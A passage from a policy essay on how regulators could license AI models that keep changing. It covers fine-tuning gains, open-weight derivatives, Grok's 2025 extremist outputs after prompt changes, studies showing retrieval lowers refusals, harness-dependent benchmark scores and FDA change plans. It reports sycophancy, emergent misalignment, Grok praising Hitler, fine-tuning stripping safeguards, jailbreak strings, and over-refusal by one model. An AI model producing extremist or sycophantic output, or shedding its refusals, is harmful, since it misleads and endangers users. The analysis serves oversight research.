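The episode is also evidence against letting firms decide whether their own changes are big enough to report. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively. It later concluded that "There’s no such thing as a 'small' launch". If its licence had covered one exact set of weights, the company would have had to apply before releasing the update, however minor it thought the change. It could have gone back to the previous version without a new application, because those weights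 were already licensed, but a corrected model would have needed another review.

### How much ability a cheap change can add

Regulators who worry about catastrophes want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, as well as whether it flatters users or acts maliciously. A small amount of extra training can increase a model's capabilities. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) measures such gains by estimating how much more computing the developer would have needed in the original training to get the same improvement.

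Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing C, and fine-tuning then raises its score on a benchmark (a standard test). The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C, where C′ is the amount of computing needed to reach the higher score without fine-tuning. For example, the gain is 5 if the model would have needed five times as much original training to match its fine-tuned version.

Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from other researchers' results rather than running their own experiments. Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 took roughly 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The table lists this method and four others that involve further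 training.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a copy to rate 100 candidate solutions and submit the best | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
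| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | More than 67 on mathematics benchmarks, about 5 on other science tests | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

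Most of the surveyed methods, including some that leave the weights alone, had gains above 5, meaning they improved benchmark performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. A legal threshold based on training compute can therefore miss large improvements from fine-tuning. For example, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is at a fifth of the 10^26 threshold in *Certified Safe*. Fine-tuning with a gain of 5 would make it score like a model at the threshold, at least on the benchmark used to measure the gain. If the fine-tuning used 1% of the original compute, the total would rise only to 2.02 × 10^25 FLOP, still far below the threshold.

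However, the gain measures performance on particular tests, while extra original training usually improves a model much more widely. In the InstructGPT row, the gain is in the thousands on one kind of task, but there is no gain on many others. Some estimates are also simple extrapolations from a few models. One extrapolation gave a gain of 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these results implausible. The figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since built several of these methods into their releases, so an outsider who applied the same methods to a current model would probably gain less.

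*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that fine-tuning is this cheap but argues that it rarely alters a model's general capabilities, though it allows that a small amount may sometimes create new ones. It proposes counting fine-tuning towards a legal threshold when the training is extensive enough to give the model new capabilities. That is a sensible aim, but somebody has to test the fine-tuned model to find out whether it has them. Davidson and colleagues would instead leave a margin, or "safety buffer", so that protective measures begin before a model reaches the level of ability regulators consider hazardous. A developer can apply that margin once, at release, without knowing what each customer will do.

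### Open weights

Developers cannot track or recall the copies of open-weight models that others alter, and there are now many of them. Alibaba's Qwen models have the most derivatives of any family, meaning models that people have made from them. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site in August 2026. Hugging Face also counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. People added 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives to the site a day in the first seven months of the year.

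The Qwen family alone gains 180 to 210 modified models a day, or about 66,000 to 77,000 a year. If a rule treated each one as a new product, and one reviewer could clear one model per working day, the regulator would need 300 to 350 reviewers for Qwen models alone.

Many of the derivatives would not be worth the effort. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains that the total can include combinations of existing models and compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper computers. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads as meaningful. A regulator could use a similar filter, but downloads are a poor guide to risk, since a dangerous model can cause harm even if only one person uses it.

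The public count also leaves out private copies, since a company that downloads Qwen, fine-tunes it on its own documents and runs it on its own computers doesn't have to post anything. Download records count requests for files, not what people do with the files afterwards. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it ran every copy of the model in ChatGPT. Alibaba could publish a corrected Qwen, but it could not remove a faulty copy from a landlord's computer.

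### A licence for "these weights"

If a licence covers one exact set of weights, comparing files can't distinguish a compressed copy from a modified version that now recommends bank robbery, since neither matches the original. Regulators need another way to tell them apart, or they have to review every modified version.

For severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, the case against reviewing every change is strong. Most fine-tunes seem to have little effect on these risks. They adapt a model to a company's style or subject without giving it new general abilities, and Wang and colleagues' models stayed aligned when fine-tuned on correct data. Even emergent misalignment mainly changes what a model is inclined to say, since the original model was already able to suggest a robbery. However, fine-tuning can weaken safety training, and Williams and colleagues point out that a small amount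 may be enough to remove safeguards.

That is a problem for any threshold based on computing power, such as the EU's, which treats the modifier as the provider of a new model when the further training uses more than a third of the original compute. The insecure-code experiment used far less. If its examples averaged 500 text fragments each, the file held 3 million. Davidson and colleagues put the original training of GPT-4, a predecessor of GPT-4o, at roughly 10 trillion. On those figures, the fine-tuning processed less than a millionth as much text. A threshold low enough to cover it would cover nearly every fine-tune.

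Williams and colleagues consider several alternatives. A regulator could cover only large companies, which are easy to identify, but size is a poor measure of risk. Or it could cover only those who control the weights, since they may be better placed to reduce the risks. That would leave out people who fine-tune through an API, but Williams and colleagues suggest the original developer has more power to act in those cases. OpenAI, for example, could inspect the training files customers send to its servers.

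Testing the changed model addresses the regulator's concern more directly. The modifier could rerun the original safety tests and apply for a new licence only if the results had changed by more than a set amount. Automated tests would make this affordable for many companies. But the tests would have to include prompts that resemble the new training data, because *Conditional misalignment* found that such prompts still revealed bad behaviour after general questions had stopped doing so. Only the property company has its letters, so it would have to write those prompts itself.

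## Changes that leave the weights alone: system prompts, retrieval and tools

A company can also change how its product behaves without training the model further. Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on Musk's social network X when a user mentions its account in a post. Twice in 2025 it began posting extremist material, and both times xAI blamed something other than the language model.

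### Grok's instructions in 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies on X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. It did so when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). When a user asked why it was obsessed with the topic, Grok replied that its creators had told it to address the subject, SpaceDaily reported. The reply was roughly right, but it was weak evidence of Grok's instructions because a chatbot can invent an account of them.

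The outbursts stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on 15 May, it issued a statement blaming an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI admitted that somebody had bypassed its review of prompt changes. It had reversed the change and promised further checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It also promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) noted. No regulator seems to have responded publicly to the May incident.

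A licence that covered the exact system prompt would have made the May change illegal. But xAI's own rules already forbade the change, and the person responsible evaded them. The prompt was also restored before an official could have opened a case.

The second incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated some of the code that handles requests to Grok's account on X. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). During that time Grok praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI froze the account on the evening of 8 July, but people could still talk to Grok privately, KEYT reported.

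On Saturday 12 July xAI apologised and said the update had reactivated old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, so extremist posts got extremist replies. The company blamed these instructions rather than the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

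xAI said that it had deleted the old code and restructured the system, and that it would publish the new system prompt. It had been publishing prompts since May, but when Willison searched the history of the published versions, he could not find the sentence about political correctness. The public copy had not matched the product. xAI updated the published prompts by hand, and he recommended that it set up the repository to update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. A regulator that relied on filed copies of prompts would need the same arrangement.

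The July fault also shows how a narrow legal definition could miss a change. An engineer who edits the code that assembles a prompt may change the model's instructions without opening the file called "system prompt". A rule would work better if it covered all the standing text that reaches the model, whichever program puts it there.

On 9 July a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content for allegedly insulting President Erdogan, Atatürk and religious values, and the Ankara prosecutor opened an investigation. This was Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). On the same day Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially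 asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. The Commission said the next day that it was in touch with X, and the following Monday it called in xAI's representatives, according to Kolodny's *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts*.

In November the Commission was in touch with X about Grok again. Its spokesman called the chatbot's output "appalling" and said that X had an obligation to act on risks relating to Grok (Foo, 2025, *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*). That obligation falls on the company that runs the platform, so European officials never had to decide whether Grok with new instructions was a new product. However, they could act only once the posts were public.

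Both explanations are xAI's own, and outsiders had no independent way to confirm that the weights hadn't changed.

### What retrieval does to refusals

xAI described another fault that month, this time in its new model, Grok 4. The model has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, where it found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI responded by adjusting the prompts, according to the statement that Willison reproduced. In the surname case nobody needed to alter Grok for its answer to change, because other people had changed what the web said about it.

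Retrieval can also weaken a model's refusals, even when every document is reputable. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested this in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* with 5,592 harmful questions and 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for retrieval. Each model answered each question first without documents, then with the five most relevant paragraphs that a search program found in English Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe.

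Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the documents. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. It gave unsafe answers in seven of the study's 16 risk categories without the documents and in all 16 with them. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

Only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question, although Wikipedia had seemed the obvious source of the problem because it has articles on explosives and famous computer viruses. The table separates those sets from the harmless ones for six of the models.

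| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With harmless documents | With at least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The overall rate for Llama-3-8B is the average of its two document columns, weighted by how often each kind of document set came up: 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%. So more than four-fifths of its unsafe answers came when the documents were harmless. Removing every harmful page from a company's library would lower the rate only to 7.9%.

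The last three rows are the exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the effect. Zephyr-Beta, which its makers had trained with little regard for safety, was already so unsafe that adding documents made little difference. Gemma-7B looked safe only because it was bad at using documents and refused 22% of a separate set of harmless questions.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers to find out how harmless text could produce them. Sometimes the model applied the information to a harmful purpose, as when it drew on a document about police GPS trackers to advise on evading pursuit. At other times it ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added information from its training. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse questions asked without documents, and that a request to summarise sources is too unlike those questions to trigger a refusal.

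Later studies agree that retrieval can weaken a model's refusals but disagree on when. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five small models access to Wikipedia or the open web and let them decide when to search. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of one set of harmful requests without retrieval and 85% with Wikipedia. A small Gemma model's refusal rate on another set fell from 88% to 63%. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues concluded that the presence of retrieved text lowered refusals, whatever it contained. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that web pages raised compliance only if they were relevant to the request, but that even pages warning against the harmful act raised it, by 25% on average.

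Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible causes by choosing which documents the models received. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models in four ways: without documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same subject that lacked it, and with random harmless articles. All five models gave the most harmful answers when the document contained the answer, and the fewest with random articles. Documents on the same subject had little or no effect on three models and a slight effect on a fourth, but made Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B clearly more harmful.

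This only partly replicates the earlier result. Harmless documents, which made most of the first 11 models worse, had a clear effect on one model in five here. The two studies used different models and different tests of harmlessness. An and colleagues counted a document as harmful only if two automatic judges flagged it, so some useful pages may have passed as harmless. Neither group tested the large commercial models of 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, an obstacle a regulator could remove.

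For deciding whether one safety test can cover many products, how the models rank matters more than their rates. An and colleagues thought that the safest model without documents would probably also be the safest with them, and Phi-4 was the safest both ways in the later study. But a regulator who ranked that study's five models by a test without retrieval would have put Qwen third, although it was the least safe with relevant documents.

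An and colleagues used a computer search to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer questions it would normally refuse. Most of these strings stopped working once the model had documents to read. Without documents, the model handled ordinary harmful questions more safely but was more vulnerable to these attacks.

Little of this would be a concern for the landlords' assistant, whose documents are leases and repair logs. If the company also let it search the web, a regulator would learn much less from the earlier tests.

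### One model, two harnesses

Grok's instructions and the Wikipedia paragraphs mostly affected what a model would write, but scaffolding can affect what a model is able to do. An unusually clear example came in September 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same test for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, on the day it launched.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% in its Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness.

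The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in what the model has available from one turn to the next. In the Standard harness, the model can write notes and choose which to keep, and it has to plan from those notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations so that earlier work still fits into the input. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

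ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, the limit on computing per answer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same Astra weights scored from 17.5% to 99.9%. With no reasoning in the adapter, Astra beat its best Standard score by 34 points, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% Standard run.

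ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the "apples-to-apples" one, because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. On that harness GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8%, so Astra scored about eight times as high. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which makes the improvement look nearly 13-fold. The Next Web admits that its own launch report did this. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model had effectively reached human parity. That claim also depends on the adapter, with which Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

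A regulator who wants to know what customers could get the product to do should look at the higher score, since customers can use the features that produced it. The lower score is still the fair one for comparing models. Puzzle games are not a safety test, and scaffolding may add much less to other skills. But a legal threshold based on training compute would capture neither the difference between the two scores nor the compute-equivalent gains from fine-tuning.

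Safety test results also depend on the set-up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so its result does not describe the product with them switched on.

### Sixty configurations

A test is direct evidence only about the configuration tested. If a developer's customers can use one set of weights with one of five system prompts, one of four sets of tools and one of three retrieval sources, there are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible configurations.

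With five system prompts, four sets of tools and three retrieval sources, a single model can run in 60 configurations. Rewriting one prompt replaces 12 of them, because each prompt is used with every combination of tools and sources. Changing one set of tools replaces 15, and changing one retrieval source replaces 20. If customers revise each prompt once a month, all 60 configurations are new every month, even though the tools and weights have not changed.

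A regulator could test far fewer configurations if each part had a separate effect on risk. It would test one configuration, then swap in the other four prompts, the other three tool sets and the other two sources one at a time. That takes 1 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 10 tests, and the regulator could work out the risk of the remaining configurations by adding the effects.

Studies of retrieval give some reason to doubt that the effects add up like this. Yu and colleagues tested a system prompt that told the model to consider ethical and legal problems before it searched and again before it answered. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose with the extra instructions from 89% to 94% when it searched the web, but fell from 85% to 76% when it searched Wikipedia. The margins of error overlap, so these differences may be due to chance. If they are real, judging whether the prompt makes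 the model safer requires knowing where the model gets its documents.

### Testing the worst configuration

*Certified Safe* proposes that testers draw out a model's worst behaviour, which suggests how a regulator could avoid counting configurations. The regulator would test the most capable or least guarded configuration and treat its risk as an upper bound. If that configuration is at least as risky as any other that customers might use, and its risk is acceptable, the regulator can approve them all.

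Testing a model at its most capable works best for dangerous abilities. Suppose that testers switch off the classifiers, fine-tune away the model's refusals and give it the best tools they can find, and that specialists still can't get useful help with a biological weapon. A property company's system prompt is then very unlikely to make the model useful for that purpose. The licence could therefore attach to the weights, and the company could rewrite its prompt every day without seeking approval.

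Testing a model with its safeguards off works less well if the model fails. The regulator then knows that the weights are dangerous without safeguards, but knows little about a product that includes them. The developer will reasonably ask for a judgement on the safeguarded version, and the safeguard classifiers become part of what the regulator approves, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Refusing every such product would be simpler, but the regulator would have to refuse more products as models improve, since more models would fail with their safeguards off.

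The bound can also go out of date quickly, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. In July 2026, weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score once OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, Sol completed all six levels. An evaluator who had assumed the official harness was the best available would have set the upper bound at a third of the score the same model reached with those settings.

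A more careful evaluator would have tried the developer's own settings, both of which already existed. Scaffolding that nobody has built yet is harder to test. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including planners, search programs and small software libraries. For a maze with guards, it began with a pathfinding program and added others for combat and for predicting patrols. Testers can list the tools a customer connects, but not the ones a model will write during a task.

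Regulators can allow for this by keeping a margin below the dangerous level, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, and by repeating the tests, as *Certified Safe* proposes. It is unclear how large a margin would be enough. A threefold gain from two settings on one set of games is weak evidence of how much improved scaffolding would help someone attack a power grid, and the only way to find out is to build the scaffolding and test it.

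Worst-case testing is not useful for some harms. Grok's failures in 2025 required only a few sentences of instructions, with no added ability or missing filter. If testers may write any system prompt, they can tell a model to insult people, and many models will obey. The worst case is then so bad that every product fails, including those that nobody has told to insult anyone. If testers use only reasonable prompts, they have to guess which reasonable-looking sentence will cause harm, and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" might well have looked reasonable to them.

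Testing the bare model suits rare and severe dangers, for which a regulator may accept a strict test. Everyday behaviour needs testing in the product customers use, and again when the product's instructions change. If new scaffolding lets the model exceed a limit set by earlier tests, the developer can withdraw a feature or tighten a classifier, but only for copies on its own servers.

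## How the FDA handles medical software that changes

The FDA already regulates software that its makers keep changing. It treats medical software as a device, and its device rules differ a good deal from the drug rules that advocates of AI licensing usually have in mind.

When the FDA approves a drug, it approves an application that fixes the active ingredient, the dose, the label and the method of manufacture. A different active ingredient needs a new application. For smaller changes, the procedure under 21 CFR 314.70 depends on how much the change could affect the drug's quality, and through that its safety or effectiveness. A company that wants to alter the formulation must wait for the FDA's approval. For a moderate change, the company notifies the agency and may sell the altered product after 30 days, or in some cases immediately, such as when it adds a warning to the label. The company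 lists minor changes, such as an editorial correction to the label, in an annual report.

### Intended use

Every update to a program changes its file, so comparing samples doesn't work for software as it does for tablets. The FDA therefore identifies a device partly by its intended use, the purpose the manufacturer offers it for. Suppose a firm sells doctors a program that turns glucose readings into charts, and then offers the same program to patients for deciding how much insulin to take. The firm has made a major change to the intended use and needs the FDA's permission again, even though the code is the same.

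The kind of permission depends on the device's risk. For the riskiest devices, the manufacturer has to show safety and effectiveness directly. Most moderate-risk devices go through a lighter procedure, the 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale with the same intended use. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can take the De Novo route.

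A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software breaks this test into smaller questions. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only returns the device to its cleared specification, doesn't need a new clearance. The manufacturer must get one if a change introduces a new risk of significant harm, requires a new safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects how well the device does its clinical job.

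OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 would have counted as a restoration under these rules. The sycophantic update before it is harder to classify. Device manufacturers decide for themselves whether a change needs clearance, so one that expected an update to be subtle, as OpenAI did, could have released it without asking the FDA. It would still have had to review, approve and document the change, as the FDA (2025) reminds firms in its clearance letters. If it wrongly decided not to file, it would be selling the product illegally.

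The FDA also expects manufacturers to compare a new version with the last one the agency cleared, rather than the last one they sold. A series of small changes can therefore add up to one that needs a new 510(k). *Certified Safe* has no equivalent provision.

### The predetermined change control plan

Under these rules alone, a company that retrained its software every few months might have to file a new 510(k) each time. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets a manufacturer get permission for certain future changes along with permission for the device. The agency cleared the first plans as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress did not provide for them until 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug,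 and Cosmetic Act. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a provider determines in advance.

The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In both versions a plan has three parts, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining a program that reads X-rays on images from another make of scanner.
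2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It includes the data, the tests and the scores that count as a pass.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Officials review the plan together with the device. Once they accept it, the manufacturer can make any listed change without another application, as long as the change passes the agreed tests. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the ordinary rule applies, and it must assess whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

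In the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, Congress set two conditions on plans for 510(k) devices. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't sell a poor product on the promise of fixing it later. It must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. Another rule in the Code lets other firms use as a predicate only the version that the FDA originally cleared. Without that rule, a competitor could claim equivalence to an updated version the FDA had never examined, and another firm could then claim equivalence to the competitor's device.

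### An insulin app and its plan

UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A doctor uses a web portal to enter a treatment plan that specifies the type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, glucose targets and the method for adjusting the dose. At home, the patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by filling in fields or talking to a conversational agent. Software on UpDoc's servers calculates the next dose from the doctor's settings. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

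The FDA received the 510(k) on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app on 23 December. The predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that has no conversational agent. The company submitted software documentation, software tests, and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app without dangerous mistakes, but it did not submit a clinical trial.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes the change plan in some detail, although officials wrote that the plan had six categories of change and listed only five. The table covers eight possible changes. It applies the plan to the first five and the ordinary rule to the last three, which are not in the plan.

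| Change to UpDoc | New submission? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add Spanish to the app's screens and instructions | No | The plan lists it as an interface improvement |
| Take glucose readings from Apple HealthKit | No | The plan lists it, if imported values match manual entries exactly |
| Add a newly approved insulin | No | The plan lists it as a product update |
| Raise the maximum dose that a doctor can set | No | The plan lists it as an adjustment to default values |
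| Add rules for insulin at mealtimes | No | The plan lists it, if the dosing logic stays deterministic |
| Offer the app to people with type 1 diabetes | Yes | It is a major change to the intended use |
| Let a language model choose the dose | Almost certainly | It could significantly affect safety |
| Replace the language model that talks to patients | Depends | UpDoc has to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety |

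The plan requires UpDoc to keep its dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose, and to leave the core clinical decisions unchanged. Every automated test must pass, and the company must tell users about each change. These conditions explain why the FDA could let the company raise a maximum insulin dose on its own authority. The calculation is ordinary code, so testers can check it exactly, and a doctor still sets the dose limits for each patient.

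A different language model could cause harm even if it never chose a dose. If a patient says her reading was 115 and the model records 150, the calculator will work correctly but use the wrong number. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software through the FDA, identifies this kind of mistake as the main risk. Yet the listed changes do not include replacing the model, and the requirement for exact matches applies to data imported from other sources.

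UpDoc also seems to be the first device built on a large language model that the FDA has authorised. The claim comes from the company, which announced the clearance on 25 June 2026 and, according to McGuireWoods (2026), described UpDoc as the first software device with patient-facing language models. The FDA's public summary doesn't mention a language model. A 2024 press report said that UpDoc used several, including GPT-4 and one of Google's medical models, but Innolitics found no model, version or prompt in the public record of the clearance. In June, Innolitics couldn't tell whether the announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one, but by August it was treating the December clearance as an example of a language-model device. The confidential application may well name the model, but outsiders can't check whether patients are still talking to the one the FDA reviewed.

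Other generative products are at an earlier stage. In March 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to Cognita Chest X-Ray, a model that drafts radiology reports (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). The designation gives the company closer contact with the agency and priority in review, but it still needs the FDA's permission to sell the model.

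Most AI devices reach the market without a change plan. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, and only 12 of the records mention a plan. It also counts 12 Special 510(k)s, a quicker procedure for manufacturers changing their own cleared devices. Some of those companies had changed which patients the device was for or what results it gave, so manufacturers still file new submissions for large changes.

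### When a chatbot is a medical device

In November 2024 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting, which was about generative AI. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, opened by emphasising how hard the technology was to regulate, according to Medtech Insight's *Generative AI Devices The Focus Of First FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee*. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and is taking comments until 19 October. The paper does not change policy, and the FDA expressly leaves open whether it would need new legal powers for some of the ideas.

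In the paper the agency says that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The same language model can therefore be inside or outside the rules:

- A general chatbot that answers a stray question about insulin is probably not a device, because the firm doesn't offer it for treating diabetes.
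- An app that runs on the same model and promises to adjust a patient's insulin is a device.
- A tool that uses the model to write up a doctor's notes may well fall outside the rules, since its purpose is clerical.
- A tool that suggests a treatment to a doctor can also fall outside them, if it supports the doctor's judgement and she can check the basis for the suggestion herself.

This keeps the FDA's work manageable, since officials don't have to review every language model just because someone will ask it a medical question. But it also gives firms a reason not to advertise medical uses, because a firm whose chatbot gives medical advice to millions can more easily stay outside the device rules if it never says so publicly.

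The discussion paper would make that harder for some products. The FDA is considering rating a function's risk by how far it directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Officials would look at how a conversation is likely to develop, because a chat that starts with general information can end in an instruction. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't necessarily make an instruction less directive. However, Covington points out that the agency leaves open the prior question of whether a given function is a device at all.

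### When another company owns the model

Many medical products will run on a model owned by a company such as OpenAI or Google. The FDA proposes to test the finished product as customers will use it, with its prompts, retrieval and guardrails, instead of the model alone. In effect, the FDA regulates a configuration with a stated purpose. The manufacturer is responsible for that configuration, even when it can't find out how the model's owner trained the model or when the owner will update it.

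If OpenAI changed the model behind an insulin app, the app could behave differently even though its manufacturer had changed nothing. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such updates. For changes in general, it is considering responses from a note in the manufacturer's own records to authorisation in advance, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A manufacturer could repeat the tests it passed before sale and compare the results. Its contract could also require the model's owner to give notice of updates or keep a fixed version running.

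Innolitics suggested to the FDA in 2024 that manufacturers rerun a performance test every night. How much this would catch depends on the size of the test. Suppose the app made no mistakes before an update. If the update raises its error rate to 1%, a nightly run of 300 independent questions has a 95% chance of producing at least one error, because 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. If the update raises the rate to 0.1%, the chance is only 26%. The questions also have to cover whatever changed. OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o, for example, did not cover sycophancy.

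The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's architecture, training data, known failures and arrangements for announcing updates. Manufacturers could then refer to the file in their own applications without reading it. This would partly solve the problem Carpenter and Ezell raise, that deployers can't see developers' proprietary information. But the agency acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose. A company that sells a model to millions of customers may not give much weight to the few that make insulin apps. The file also wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use.

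Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* a gap that contracts and notices wouldn't fill. The FDA's quality rules require a manufacturer to test again after it changes the design, but a generative product's performance can drift even when nobody has made a distinct change. For example, xAI's change logs would not have recorded the web meme from which Grok 4 got its surname.

### Change plans for general-purpose AI

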